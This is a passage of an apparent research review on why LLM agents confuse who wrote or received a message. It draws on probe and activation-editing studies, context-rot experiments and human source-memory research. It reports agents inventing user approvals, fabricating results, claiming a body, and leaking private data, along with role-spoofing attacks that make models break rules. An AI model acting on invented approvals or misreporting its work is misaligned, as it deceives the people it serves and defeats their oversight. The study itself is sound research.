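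Long contexts can also make agents give up. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models searching for answers to difficult questions. As the context grew, the agents more often quit or submitted an answer they had described as unverified in their reasoning. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Xia and colleagues also tested deleting parts of the context. When they kept only the last three exchanges, these endings almost disappeared, though many more runs never finished. Deleting only the older reasoning also helped, even though it made the contexts longer. On one benchmark, Qwen3.5's average context grew from about 58,000 to 72,000 tokens. The content of the context therefore mattered, as well as its length.

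*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) may report the experiment most relevant to an agent's assigned role. Models debugged a fictional web application under eight formatting rules, some of which were requirements and others prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but in 33% at turn 16. Over the same turns, it always included a required incident number. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Repeating the rules early enough restored obedience.

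Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution, but dilution alone should weaken both kinds of rule. The model may have kept following the requirement because the required number appears in all of its earlier responses and is easy to copy from there, whereas a ban leaves nothing to copy. If so, the model may have met the requirement with little use of the original instruction.

### Length or number of steps

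Agents would fail more often in long runs even if their use of the context never got worse. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) therefore distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can read at once.

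Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of context length from that of the number of steps. Nine models worked through tasks of up to 32 steps, such as keeping account balances up to date. In one condition, Mittal shortened the context to recent history and a carried-over state. Accuracy then fell faster as the number of steps grew, though a shorter context should have helped if length were the problem. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline.

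This is weaker evidence against the long-context view than it appears. Shortening the history also removed the model's earlier working, which it may have needed. Thirty-two short steps probably don't fill much of a context, and the models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are several generations old. Performance also worsened during long runs, with accuracy per step falling from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third.

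*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a small amount of extra text can make a model lose count. In a ledger test, the small model Qwen3-8B processed 400 entries and numbered each one. It never miscounted in 20 runs, but when a block of irrelevant text was put before each new entry, it miscounted in all 20. The block was never kept in the history and made the typical prompt only about 800 tokens longer at step 100, so the total length of the context can hardly explain the errors. In a later experiment with the same kind of block, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs when an exact reminder of the count came before each message.

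### Why a false author, or a human body?

These results fit some of the recorded failures well. An agent that uses its context badly will overlook instructions, act on outdated facts and contradict promises it made days earlier. The invented shopkeeper who takes an order on Monday and denies it on Tuesday could be a case of state drift.

Dilution does not as easily explain why an agent would invent a message from its user. It could weaken the markers that show who is speaking, since they are tokens like any others, but we would then expect the model to mistake users' messages for its own about as often as the reverse. In reported cases, the agent nearly always attributes its own words to the user. The reporting bias that Dwyer suspects could account for some of this imbalance. But a weakened marker does not explain why Claude wrote a fluent and relevant reply in Dwyer's voice.

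Li and colleagues' result comes closest to filling this gap. As their chatbot's own prompt lost influence, the chatbot adopted the manner of the other speaker, whose messages made up half of the conversation. Ye and colleagues found something that may be related: models treat text as less like a system message the later it appears in the context. Length might therefore weaken the original instruction and leave the model to follow whatever pattern is strongest in the recent text. In this explanation, length is only part of the cause.

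Weakened instructions would also explain why nothing stopped Claudius from claiming to have a body and wear a blazer, but not why the claim arose. One of Chroma's tests produced a similar case. Asked to copy out a text that repeated the word "golden" thousands of times, Qwen3-8B wrote instead that it was not in the mood, needed some fresh air and might go to the beach. None of this was in the prompt. In other trials of the same task, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of meaningless syllables, or what looks like part of a web address about sheriff's deputies in Orange County. The long, repetitive input disrupted both models' copying, but the text they produced instead must have come from somewhere else, most likely their training.

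None of the experiments described here tested whether a model could say who had written a particular message, so the evidence linking long contexts to misattributed messages rests on users' impressions. Those impressions are hard to interpret because a long session also contains more steps, more of the agent's own writing and more compactions, any of which could be the real cause. Some failures also came early, as when OpenClaw invented its results in response to a single simple request. In Vending-Bench, the simulated shop, agents' breakdowns were not clearly connected to when their context windows filled up.

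## The view that models do not reliably register who is speaking

The second explanation is that the model gives little weight to the labels that show who is speaking, and infers the speaker mainly from how the text sounds and where it appears in the context. If a shopkeeping agent itself writes "yes, cut the prices", it may treat the sentence as the owner's because it sounds like something the owner would say.

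Such a weakness would be hard to notice in ordinary use, because a message's style nearly always matches its role label. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a two-layer model could identify the role reliably by finding the last genuine control token and reading the role name that follows it. But a model that guesses the role from the content also gets nearly every training conversation right, so training does little to teach it the reliable method.

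### Training a probe on labels alone

Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe for message roles, but one trained on ordinary conversations would have the same problem as the model. It might learn to detect questions and requests, and nobody could tell whether it had learned anything about user labels.

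They therefore used text that belongs to no particular speaker. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from large collections of web pages and other documents. They wrapped each passage separately in five labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which made 1,250 sequences. Some templates place reasoning before an assistant message, which would push the passage later in the sequence, so they added random filler to the other versions to keep the positions comparable.

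They then trained one probe per layer on the activations of the passage's tokens, leaving out the tokens of the label itself. The probe gives each role r a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(r | h) = e^(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k e^(w_k · h + b_k)

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constants b until the correct label gets a high probability. If a token later scores 85% for reasoning, its activations resemble those of neutral text under a reasoning label. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it could identify the labels on neutral passages it had not seen and the speakers in real conversations, although its training data contained no conversations.

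### What the probes found in real conversations

Ye and colleagues first tested a short exchange about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran the exchange through the model three times, once with the correct labels, once with no labels, and once with everything under a single user label. The table gives the average reading from a middle layer.

| Text and reading | Correct labels | No labels | All under a user label |
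|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, read as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's text, read as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's text, read as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the labels from the reasoning text hardly changed the probes' scores, and neither did falsely labeling it as user text. With the user label, the probes scored it as only 2% user-like. The probes had learned only the effect of labels, yet they responded just as strongly to text that merely sounded like reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "has a reasoning label" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way.

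The researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models, this time putting all the text under a tool label, as if a program had returned it. The users' text still scored 76% to 88% user-like and never more than 20% tool-like. The label had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which scored 85% to 98% assistant-like. The pattern held in early and late layers.

For system messages, position mattered more than the label. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, whatever text came first scored as almost 100% system-like, and the score then fell steadily. The system prompt scored only about 5%, roughly the same as the unlabelled text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, its score dropped quickly from one token to the next.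 The end of a long description of an agent's job may therefore carry less of a system message's authority than the beginning.

These readings are also somewhat related to behavior. In 160 prompts, the system message and the user message gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of system-likeness to user-likeness, measured before the model replied, predicted which instruction it would follow with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone. Ye and colleagues also showed that outsiders can exploit this confusion to make models break their rules, and that such attacks succeed more often when the probes detect more confusion.

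### How weak the labels are

Models do respond to the labels. The training passages were identical except for the label, so a probe could learn to tell them apart only because the label had changed the activations of the text after it. But the experiments show that style outweighs the label when the two conflict.

Softmax also makes the losing cue look weaker than it is. Suppose there are only two roles, and a tool label raises the tool score by 3. The probe then gives "tool" a probability of about 95%. If the style of the text also raises the user score by 5, the probe gives "user" 88% and "tool" 12%, although the label still adds 3 to the tool score. Something similar seems to have happened in the four-model test when Ye and colleagues moved users' text from a user label to a tool label in Qwen3-30B. The probability of "user" fell only from 84% to 76%, but the probability of "tool" rose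 from 4% to about 20%, so the odds of "user" over "tool" fell from about 20:1 to about 4:1.

The false label also had to cover more text than a real one does. It appeared at the start of a whole conversation, so much of the text was far from it, whereas an agent's context has a new label at every message. A probe reading is also not the same as the answer the model would give if asked who wrote something.

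### The same message from three authors

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that question in 25 open models from 14 developers. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who had two chatbots talk to each other.) For this study, they wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as an account of the entries on a ledger page. The descriptions contained no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions. They gave each model every description as an assistant message, a user message and a system message, using the model's own chat template.

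The model had not written any of these texts. A message counted as the model's own if the conversation attributed it to the assistant. A working agent is in the same position, since it also has access to its earlier messages only through the record.

Li and colleagues distinguish two things that a model might do with such a message. A self-index is a difference in the activations that marks the message as belonging to the model's own role. Self-reference is the ability to recognize the message as its own when a task requires it. To find a self-index, they measured the distance D between the activations of the same text in two roles, and computed

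R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

where A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system. If the three versions are about equally far apart, R_A is close to 1. If the assistant version stands apart from the other two, R_A is much smaller. After the first layer of Qwen3.8-27B it was 0.26, so the user and system versions were about four times closer to each other than to the assistant version.

A layer counted as carrying the self-index if the assistant version stood out most in at least 80% of the test texts. A model qualified if any layer beyond the first third met this threshold, and 13 of the 25 models qualified. In Qwen3.8-27B, the self-index was almost as strong in the last third of a message as in the first, while the difference between a user and a system label shrank by half. But these messages were only about 50 to 65 tokens long, so the result is little evidence of what happens in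 an agent's two-page report.

The researchers then asked each model whether the AI assistant, the user or the system had written the message before the question. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for anyone else's. Seven passed, and the table shows how much they differed. All but one of these results come from models that reasoned before answering; MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B answered directly.

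| Model | "You" for its own messages | "You" for others' messages, at most |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

The pass mark is lenient enough that EXAONE passed despite denying authorship of five of every six messages that the conversation assigned to it. The models that failed did so in different ways. Without reasoning, Moonlight-16B-A3B answered "you" for 66% of its own messages and up to 59% of other people's, while Seed-OSS-36B almost never did.

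All seven models that recognized their own messages had a self-index. Six others had a self-index but did not recognize their messages, and the remaining twelve had neither the index nor the ability. If the two were unrelated, the chance that all seven would be among the thirteen models with a self-index is C(13,7) / C(25,7), or about 0.4%. A self-index therefore seems necessary for recognition but not sufficient.

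Neither level was related to the models' published scores on a test of graduate-level science, and total parameter count explained only part of the difference. Training probably matters more. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, and they identified almost none of their own messages as theirs. Li and colleagues suspect that the self-index forms when developers train a model by reinforcement learning inside an agent harness, where success depends on distinguishing its own records from everything else, but they have not compared models before and after such training. If they are right, newer agents should be less prone to source confusion than older ones.

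How the conversation began affected which messages the models recognized. In the main test, the message came first, which is unusual for an assistant. When a user first asked for a short description, Gemma-4-31B recognized its own messages, which it had failed to do in the main test. However, only five of the 17 models tested this way passed, and each of them again had a self-index.

Formatting also affects the results. The template of Qwen3.8-27B places an empty reasoning block before an earlier assistant message but not before a user message. When Li and colleagues removed the block but kept the word "assistant", the model, answering without reasoning, identified only 10% of its own messages as its own, down from 79%. With reasoning, it still identified 63%. What looks like recognition of the label can therefore depend partly on a few extra tokens that a harness might well remove.

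### Removing and creating recognition

The mark and the recognition might both result from something else, so Li and colleagues changed the mark directly. At each layer they found the eight directions along which a model's own message differed most from the same text as a user message. They then replaced the message's activations x with

x + (y − x)BBᵀ

where y is the activations of the same text in the other role and B contains the eight directions. This copies over the part that carries the mark and leaves everything else in x alone.

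They did this in six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. Giving an assistant message the values of a user message removed the recognition every time, and the models answered "you" in at most 7% of cases. The reverse edit made them answer "you" for messages assigned to the user, but its strength varied. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, it closed 65% of the gap, raising the rate of "you" for these messages from 4% to about 53%. In GLM-5.3-Flash, it closed only 9%. Edits along random directions had much smaller effects, and the edited models could still multiply two numbers and report the last number in the message.

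A model might use the mark only when somebody asks about authorship, which rarely happens while an agent is working. To test this, the researchers had the models play a guessing game in which the right move depends on who wrote a message, though nobody asks. One player, the setter, picks a secret number, and the other guesses it. In one message, the writer says they are the setter. If the model wrote that message, it should reply "Go ahead", and if the user wrote it, the model should make a guess.

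MiMo and EXAONE could not play the game because they usually acted as the setter no matter who had made the announcement, a small example of an agent taking over the user's role. In preliminary games, the other four models perfectly distinguished their own announcements from the user's. When the mark was removed, gpt-oss-120b stopped acting as the setter in all 100 games, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 36 to 53 of 100, depending on the wording of the rules. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning still acted as if the message were its own, although it no longer said so.

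The last result doesn't quite fit Li and colleagues' conclusion that recognition is simply a readout of the mark. Qwen3.8-27B must have inferred its part in the game some other way, perhaps from the label, which the edits left in place. The result also means that a model's answer about who wrote a message can differ from the assumption it acts on.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Ye and colleagues found that labels make little difference, while Li and colleagues found that labels determine the answer in some models. Both teams tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so a difference between models can't explain the conflicting results, but the texts they used were different. Li and colleagues used descriptions that could have come from anybody, which left the label as the only clue. Ye and colleagues put the wrong label on text with a strong style of its own. The gpt-oss-20b model recognized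 78% of its neutral messages, but it also represented reasoning-style text under a user label as 85% reasoning. It can therefore use the label, but style outweighs the label when the two conflict.

The twelve models without a self-index may also register labels to some extent. Li and colleagues tested only whether the assistant's version stands out more than the others, and a probe can detect differences between versions that are too small to pass that test.

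Edelman and colleagues varied clues in both content and structure and asked models who had sent a particular message. In some conversations the content was misleading, and in others the text was random but part of it resembled a label. Every model they tested was often wrong in both situations. Some relied more on content and others more on structure, so the finding that style influences models more than labels do probably doesn't hold equally for all models.

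Labels can also change what a model does with a statement. Chen, Su et al. (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked it to check the work. In separate versions of the test, they also repeated the step word for word in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these versions made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Part of this increase is unrelated to roles, because the model saw the false step twice and the second copy stood on its own, so comparing the repeated versions with each other is more informative. On math problems, Llama-3.3-70B flagged the error in 3% of cases when the repeated step was in a tool result, 60% when it was in a user message and 87% when it was in memory.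 With 30 problems per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are too large to be chance.

Ordinary words can also act partly as labels. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) reports how often four models adopted a misleading statement when a word such as "Instruction:" or "Example:" came before it. Adoption rates differed by 56 to 84 percentage points between the most and least effective words, and "Example:" was always the least effective. The agents in Young's report began their invented messages with the word "Human", which may have made them more likely to mistake their own text for a person's.

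### What this explains in the recorded cases

This view helps explain Dwyer's first case. Claude wrote a short, informal instruction to deploy a website, then attributed it to Dwyer. Assistants seldom write like that, so a model that judges by style could mistake the instruction for a user's even if the harness had correctly stored it as Claude's own. Dwyer suspected instead that the harness had mislabeled it. Either explanation would account for Claude's confident denial.

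The view also explains why agents mostly attribute to users sentences the users did not write, and rarely mistake users' messages for their own. Dilution of the context could not explain this difference. The misattributed sentences sound like users, but people rarely write like an assistant. The opposite error should appear when outside text does have the agent's style, for instance when a subagent running on the same model returns a report as a tool result. In Ye and colleagues' test, assistant-style text still registered as assistant-like when it was labeled as a tool result. Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, also wrote to each other in the style of one model, and it would be interesting to know whether either mistook the other's sentences for its own.

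Probes measure how a model reads text, not what it will write next, so they don't explain why the model wrote the user's line in the first place. Li and colleagues found that in the models that recognized their own messages, replacing a user or system label with an assistant label changed the predicted next tokens about five times as much as swapping user for system. In the models with neither mark nor recognition, it changed them only about half as much. A model whose predictions depend so little on whose turn it is might be more likely to write the other speaker's lines, but this is a guess.

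The conversations in these studies were short, so the view has not been tested on the long-running agents this report covers. The studies' probes and edits also cannot be applied to Claude, the model in most of the reported cases, without access to its activations.

### Whether models know whom they are writing to

Researchers have studied the intended reader of a message much less than its author. Most tests of the reader's identity use group conversations, where the model has to work out whom a speaker is addressing. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o transcripts of three-person discussions and found it barely better than chance at this task (*An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*). Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *BEARING* (2026), every method scored about 50% to 60% on recorded group conversations, where always answering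 "the whole group" would have scored 47%.

These scores partly reflect missing information. In a real room, people show whom they are addressing by looking at them, and their words alone often don't make this clear. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, therefore separated clear remarks from ambiguous ones. They wrote 40 conversations in which two people share a virtual room with an agent, and tested three small open models. When the wording made the addressee clear, two of the models were right about whether to reply about 99% of the time. The third wrongly replied to 62% of the remarks meant for the other person, including some that used that person's name.

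When the wording was ambiguous, the two better models scored only slightly above chance, as did human readers. Al-Ratrout and colleagues then added a line stating which way the speaker was facing. The models followed it on at least 85% of turns even when it pointed to the wrong listener, and a warning that it might be wrong helped only a little. This suggests that telling an email or chat agent who will read a message could be very effective, but that telling it wrongly could do a lot of damage. The same two models rarely confused the people themselves. In 1,939 replies about the speaker, neither model attributed the other person's facts to the speaker.

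Distinguishing between recipients is closer to an agent's daily work. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) had models answer workplace questions on behalf of one employee, whose private circumstances were in the model's notes. They told the model either that only the last sender would see its reply or that the whole group would. GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 14% of one-to-one replies and 27% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% and 23%.

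To find out why the models leaked information, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them simpler questions about the same conversations, starting with who was taking part. The two small Llama models often got even this wrong, which accounted for most of their leaks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly knew who was there, but they misjudged what was suitable for a group, or answered all the simpler questions correctly and revealed the information anyway. Most of these leaks in the stronger models were therefore failures of judgment, not confusion about the audience.

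The problem may worsen in longer conversations. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested 26 models serving several people at once, reports that leading models violated privacy more as the conversation went on. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that agents' memory systems tend to lose the structure of group conversations, including details needed to track what each person knows.

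These tests are weak evidence about the failures that matter for an unattended agent, because the model only has to choose among people who are in the conversation. They don't include a nonexistent employee, like the one Claudius claimed to have spoken to, or a user who stopped reading hours ago, and the only evidence on those cases is still incident reports.

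## What research on human memory says about mistaken sources and confabulation

People make some of the same mistakes as agents. They attribute their own ideas to others, repeat a joke to the friend who told it to them, and, without meaning to deceive anyone, describe events that never happened. Psychologists explain many of these errors by arguing that people infer where a memory came from, much as a model may infer who wrote a message from how it sounds. The comparison is limited because a model, unlike a person, can reread the original words as long as they stay in its context.

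### How people judge where a memory came from

In *Reality Monitoring*, the psychologist Marcia Johnson recalls an early experiment in which people heard a short story about a spy who tossed a secret document into a fireplace with only seconds to spare. Listeners later tended to believe they had heard that the spy burned the document. The story doesn't say so, and the fire may not even have been lit. They had inferred this while making sense of the story, then remembered it as part of what they heard.

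Johnson wondered why people don't make such errors all the time. In 1981 she and Carol Raye proposed an account of reality monitoring, which is how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) described a broader framework that covers all judgments about where a memory came from, including which of two friends told a story.

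The central claim of the framework, as Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, summarize it, is that memories "do not contain labels or tags" that name their source. People infer the source from other features of the memory:

- sensory detail, such as color or pitch
- details of time and place
- meaning and emotion
- traces of the mental work that went into it, which psychologists call cognitive operations

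On average, memories of real events have more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the thinking that produced them. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no images will probably decide it came from the radio.

Most of these judgments are quick and automatic, but people can also check a memory deliberately. They may doubt it if another witness contradicts it, or trust it more after finding a train ticket that supports it. Johnson and colleagues argue that the amount of evidence a person requires can vary.

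The features of a memory can mislead people about its source. Garrison and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants heard some words from a speaker and imagined others. Participants were more likely to claim that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice instead of their own. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen. The error rate rose with the number of similar objects they had seen. If agents are like people in this respect, they will find it harder to distinguish an invented approval from a real one when their owner often writes "yes, go ahead".

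People also choose the source that seems most plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This works only when the statement came from the source people would expect.

A detailed and confident memory may still be false. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, mention a person who remembered a nonexistent tape recorder as "small, black, in a case, with no visible antenna". Claudius was similarly specific about the address where it had supposedly signed a contract.

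In *Memory identification and its failures*, the philosopher Fabrice Teroni favors an account of how people know they are remembering that is based on a feeling of familiarity rather than mainly on the memory's content. On this account, someone could recognize a memory as a memory without inspecting its details. The self-index that Li and colleagues found in some models also doesn't depend on what a message says, but it marks whose message it is, not whether the message is familiar.

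### Taking one's own ideas for someone else's, and the reverse

Garrison and colleagues tested 45 young adults on familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants saw or heard the whole pair, or received only the first word and had to supply the second. They then said the pair aloud or silently. Later, the researchers gave them the first word again and asked whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or not encountered the pair in the experiment.

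Participants judged the source more accurately if they had said the pair aloud. They also recognized their own words as their own less often when the experiment presented words through headphones instead of on a screen. This fits the framework, since a word said silently is more like a heard word than a printed one.

When participants made a mistake about a word they had supplied, they often said they had perceived it. Their mistakes about perceived words were less often claims to have supplied them. Psychologists call this an externalization bias. The measure used here somewhat exaggerates the bias, because it is the share of all errors that were about the source, and participants forgot fewer of the words they had supplied. But Garrison and colleagues cite many other studies that found the same bias, both in healthy people and in patients with schizophrenia.

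One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of thinking of something. If a memory has no trace of that effort, they conclude it must have come from someone else. Johnson and her collaborators named this the "it had to be you" effect.

The opposite error, mistaking someone else's idea for one's own, is called cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. In three experiments, *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people retrieved the ideas all influenced how often they mistook others' responses for their own. People also make source errors about actions. According to *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, they sometimes believe that they performed an action they only watched, or that they watched one they performed, probably because the two memories have so much in common.

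In the reported cases, agents nearly always attribute their own words to a user, which is consistent with an externalization bias. But these cases may underrepresent the opposite error, which resembles cryptomnesia, because few users would notice it. For instance, an agent might read a subagent's report and then say "I checked all twelve files".

### Remembering whom one has told

Destination memory, or remembering who received information rather than where it came from (source memory), is the closest human counterpart to an agent's record of its own messages. Gopie and MacLeod's *Destination Memory* (2009) compared the two kinds of memory in 60 students. Half told 50 facts to photographs of 50 famous people, one fact per photograph. The other half read 50 facts that the famous people were supposedly telling them. All the students then saw facts paired with faces and said whether they had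 seen each pair before.

Each student's score was the proportion of real pairs they accepted minus the proportion of false pairs they accepted. Scores averaged 0.60 for students who had received the facts and 0.44 for those who had told them. Both groups recognized the facts equally well, but the tellers were worse at recognizing the faces.

Gopie and MacLeod attribute this to self-focus, meaning that speakers attend to themselves and what they are saying, which leaves less attention for the listener. In a second experiment, some students told the faces personal facts, such as their zodiac sign. Their score was 0.21, compared with 0.45 for students who told general facts. In a third, some students said the famous person's name before the fact. Their hits minus false alarms were 0.50, compared with 0.36 for students who didn't say the name.

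The students saw only photographs on a screen and had no reason to care what the people pictured already knew. Lindner, Drouin and colleagues (2015) used two examiners instead of photographs in *Source and destination memory*, and noted that researchers had studied destination memory very little.

The self-focus explanation probably doesn't apply to agents, because when an agent sends an email, its tool call records both the text and the address. The remedy might still be useful. If each message opens with the recipient's name, a summary that quotes the message is more likely to keep the name with the content. This wouldn't have helped when Claudius claimed to have spoken to Sarah, who didn't exist, because people with poor destination memory forget which real person they told.

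### Confabulation in patients and in healthy people

Confabulation is best known from patients with brain damage. According to Johnson, patients with frontal lobe damage sometimes confabulate, with stories that range from the mundane to the bizarre. Some of these patients are unaware of their impairment, or know about it and don't seem to mind.

The Swiss neurologist Armin Schnider described a woman in hospital who insisted that she had to leave to feed her baby, who was by then over thirty. She was acting on a real memory, but one from decades earlier. Clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulations like this one from provoked ones, which a patient produces in answer to a question.

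According to one of several theories, which the psychologist Morris Moscovitch helped develop, patients who confabulate no longer check what they retrieve from memory. Healthy people also recall false or irrelevant things, but they usually notice that a memory doesn't fit and reject it. On this theory, a confabulating patient accepts whatever comes to mind first.

A second theory, associated with the neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba, is that the patients are confused about time. When asked what they did yesterday, they may describe what they usually did before they fell ill, because they mistake an old routine for a recent event.

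Schnider's theory is that the brain normally suppresses memories that have no bearing on the present, and that this filter fails in patients who confabulate. He tested it by showing patients a series of pictures and asking them to point out the repeats. He then showed the same pictures in a new series, with different ones repeating, and asked only about repeats within that series. Confabulating patients increasingly picked pictures that had appeared in an earlier series but not yet in the current one. They recognized the pictures correctly, but couldn't tell which memories belonged to the current task.

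The three theories overlap, since a failed filter would produce confusion about time, and a good check could catch the errors from either. Garrison and colleagues relate confabulation to source monitoring and distinguish two forms. If a real memory returns without enough information about its source, the patient may mistake it for something current. If the patient mistakes present imagination for reality, they may tell a fantastic story unrelated to any real event. The woman with the baby fits the first form, and Claudius's imaginary meeting with security looks more like the second.

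Healthy people confabulate too, especially about their own reasons. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of face photographs and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give a participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had.

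A language model is in this position whenever somebody edits its record. Developers can insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, and if a user asks for the reasons behind one, the model may well give some. The participants, however, had made a real choice a few seconds earlier and could in principle have remembered it. The model has only the edited text, so its explanation may be the most reasonable reading of that text.

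### A human memory test on language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a word-pair task adapted from research on people. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4, and two sizes of Gemma 3, with each Gemma size also tested in a second version trained to tolerate lower numerical precision.

On each trial, the model received either a complete word pair or a first word followed by a blank. It had to copy the second word if there was one and otherwise supply its own. It then rated how closely the words were related. At some point it had to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied by the task) or "internal" (its own), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

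In the first experiment, the models were asked about the source immediately, either in the same response or in a later turn of the same short exchange. All six identified all their own words correctly, but the blank was still in view and most of them leaned towards answering "internal", which made this easier. Their accuracy on supplied words varied much more. When each question came in a separate turn, Llama 3.3 was right every time, while the smaller Gemma 3 was right 47.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

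Some of the mistakes were actually copying errors. When the smaller Gemma did the whole task in one response, it failed to copy 63.2% of the supplied words, but it named the source correctly for every word it copied correctly. If a model replaces a supplied word with one of its own and then calls that word its own, it isn't clearly wrong about the source. Splitting the task into separate turns reduced the copying errors to 10.4%, but the model then correctly identified the source of only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly.

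The second experiment added a delay. The models first worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half of them with blanks, then received the first word of each pair and had to say where the second word had come from. Ranjan and colleagues ran this 200 times for each model and condition, which produced 72,000 judgments. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each response.

| Delayed test, average of six models | Own words identified | Supplied words identified |
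|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38% | 76% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models seem to be much better at recognizing supplied words. But a model that always answered "external" would get every supplied word right and every one of its own wrong. To separate real discrimination from such a preference, psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the proportion of the model's own words that it labels as its own, F is the proportion of supplied words that it labels as its own, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If the model labels both kinds of word as its own equally often, d′ is zero, regardless of which label the model uses more.

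Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of the models. They could barely distinguish their own words from supplied ones, and mostly tended to answer "external". One version of the larger Gemma misattributed all its own words in 376 of 400 runs. The exception was Llama 3.3, with a d′ of about 2.0 on the short lists and 1.6 on the long ones. A model with a d′ of 2 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 84% of the time.

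Ranjan and colleagues interpret the models' higher accuracy on supplied words as support for Johnson and Raye's account, in which perceived items leave richer sensory and contextual traces. The low d′ values make this doubtful, because if supplied words had left better evidence, the models should have been able to distinguish them from generated words. The averages can be explained equally well if the models answered "external" by default. This resembles the human externalization bias, but people in similar experiments score well above chance.

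After the delay, the models' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Within a run, their average confidence on correct and incorrect answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended mostly on which model was answering. Earlier research with the same word pairs found a similar weakness in people, who were as confident when they attributed imagined words to the wrong source as when they attributed them correctly.

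Feedback had mixed effects. Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling the sources apart on short lists, but it now tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The smaller Gemma began to give the reverse of the correct answer more often than chance. Feedback also made the models miscopy more of the supplied words, multiplying the odds of an error by 3.7. Repeatedly correcting an agent may therefore not make it more reliable about who said what.

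The delay was designed to leave the whole conversation intact. To find the answer, a model had to locate the pair and check whether a blank followed the first word, which would be trivial for a person who could reread the answer sheet. However, the models had to respond with only a source and a confidence rating, so they could not write out a search before answering. Models that reason first would probably do much better, as several did when Li and colleagues asked who had written a message.

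The software may also have affected the results. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in a program called Ollama with its default context length. If a run exceeded that length, the earliest pairs could have dropped out of the input, and the model would have had to guess. But without feedback, accuracy was about the same for 10 pairs as for 20, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

### Where the comparison with people holds

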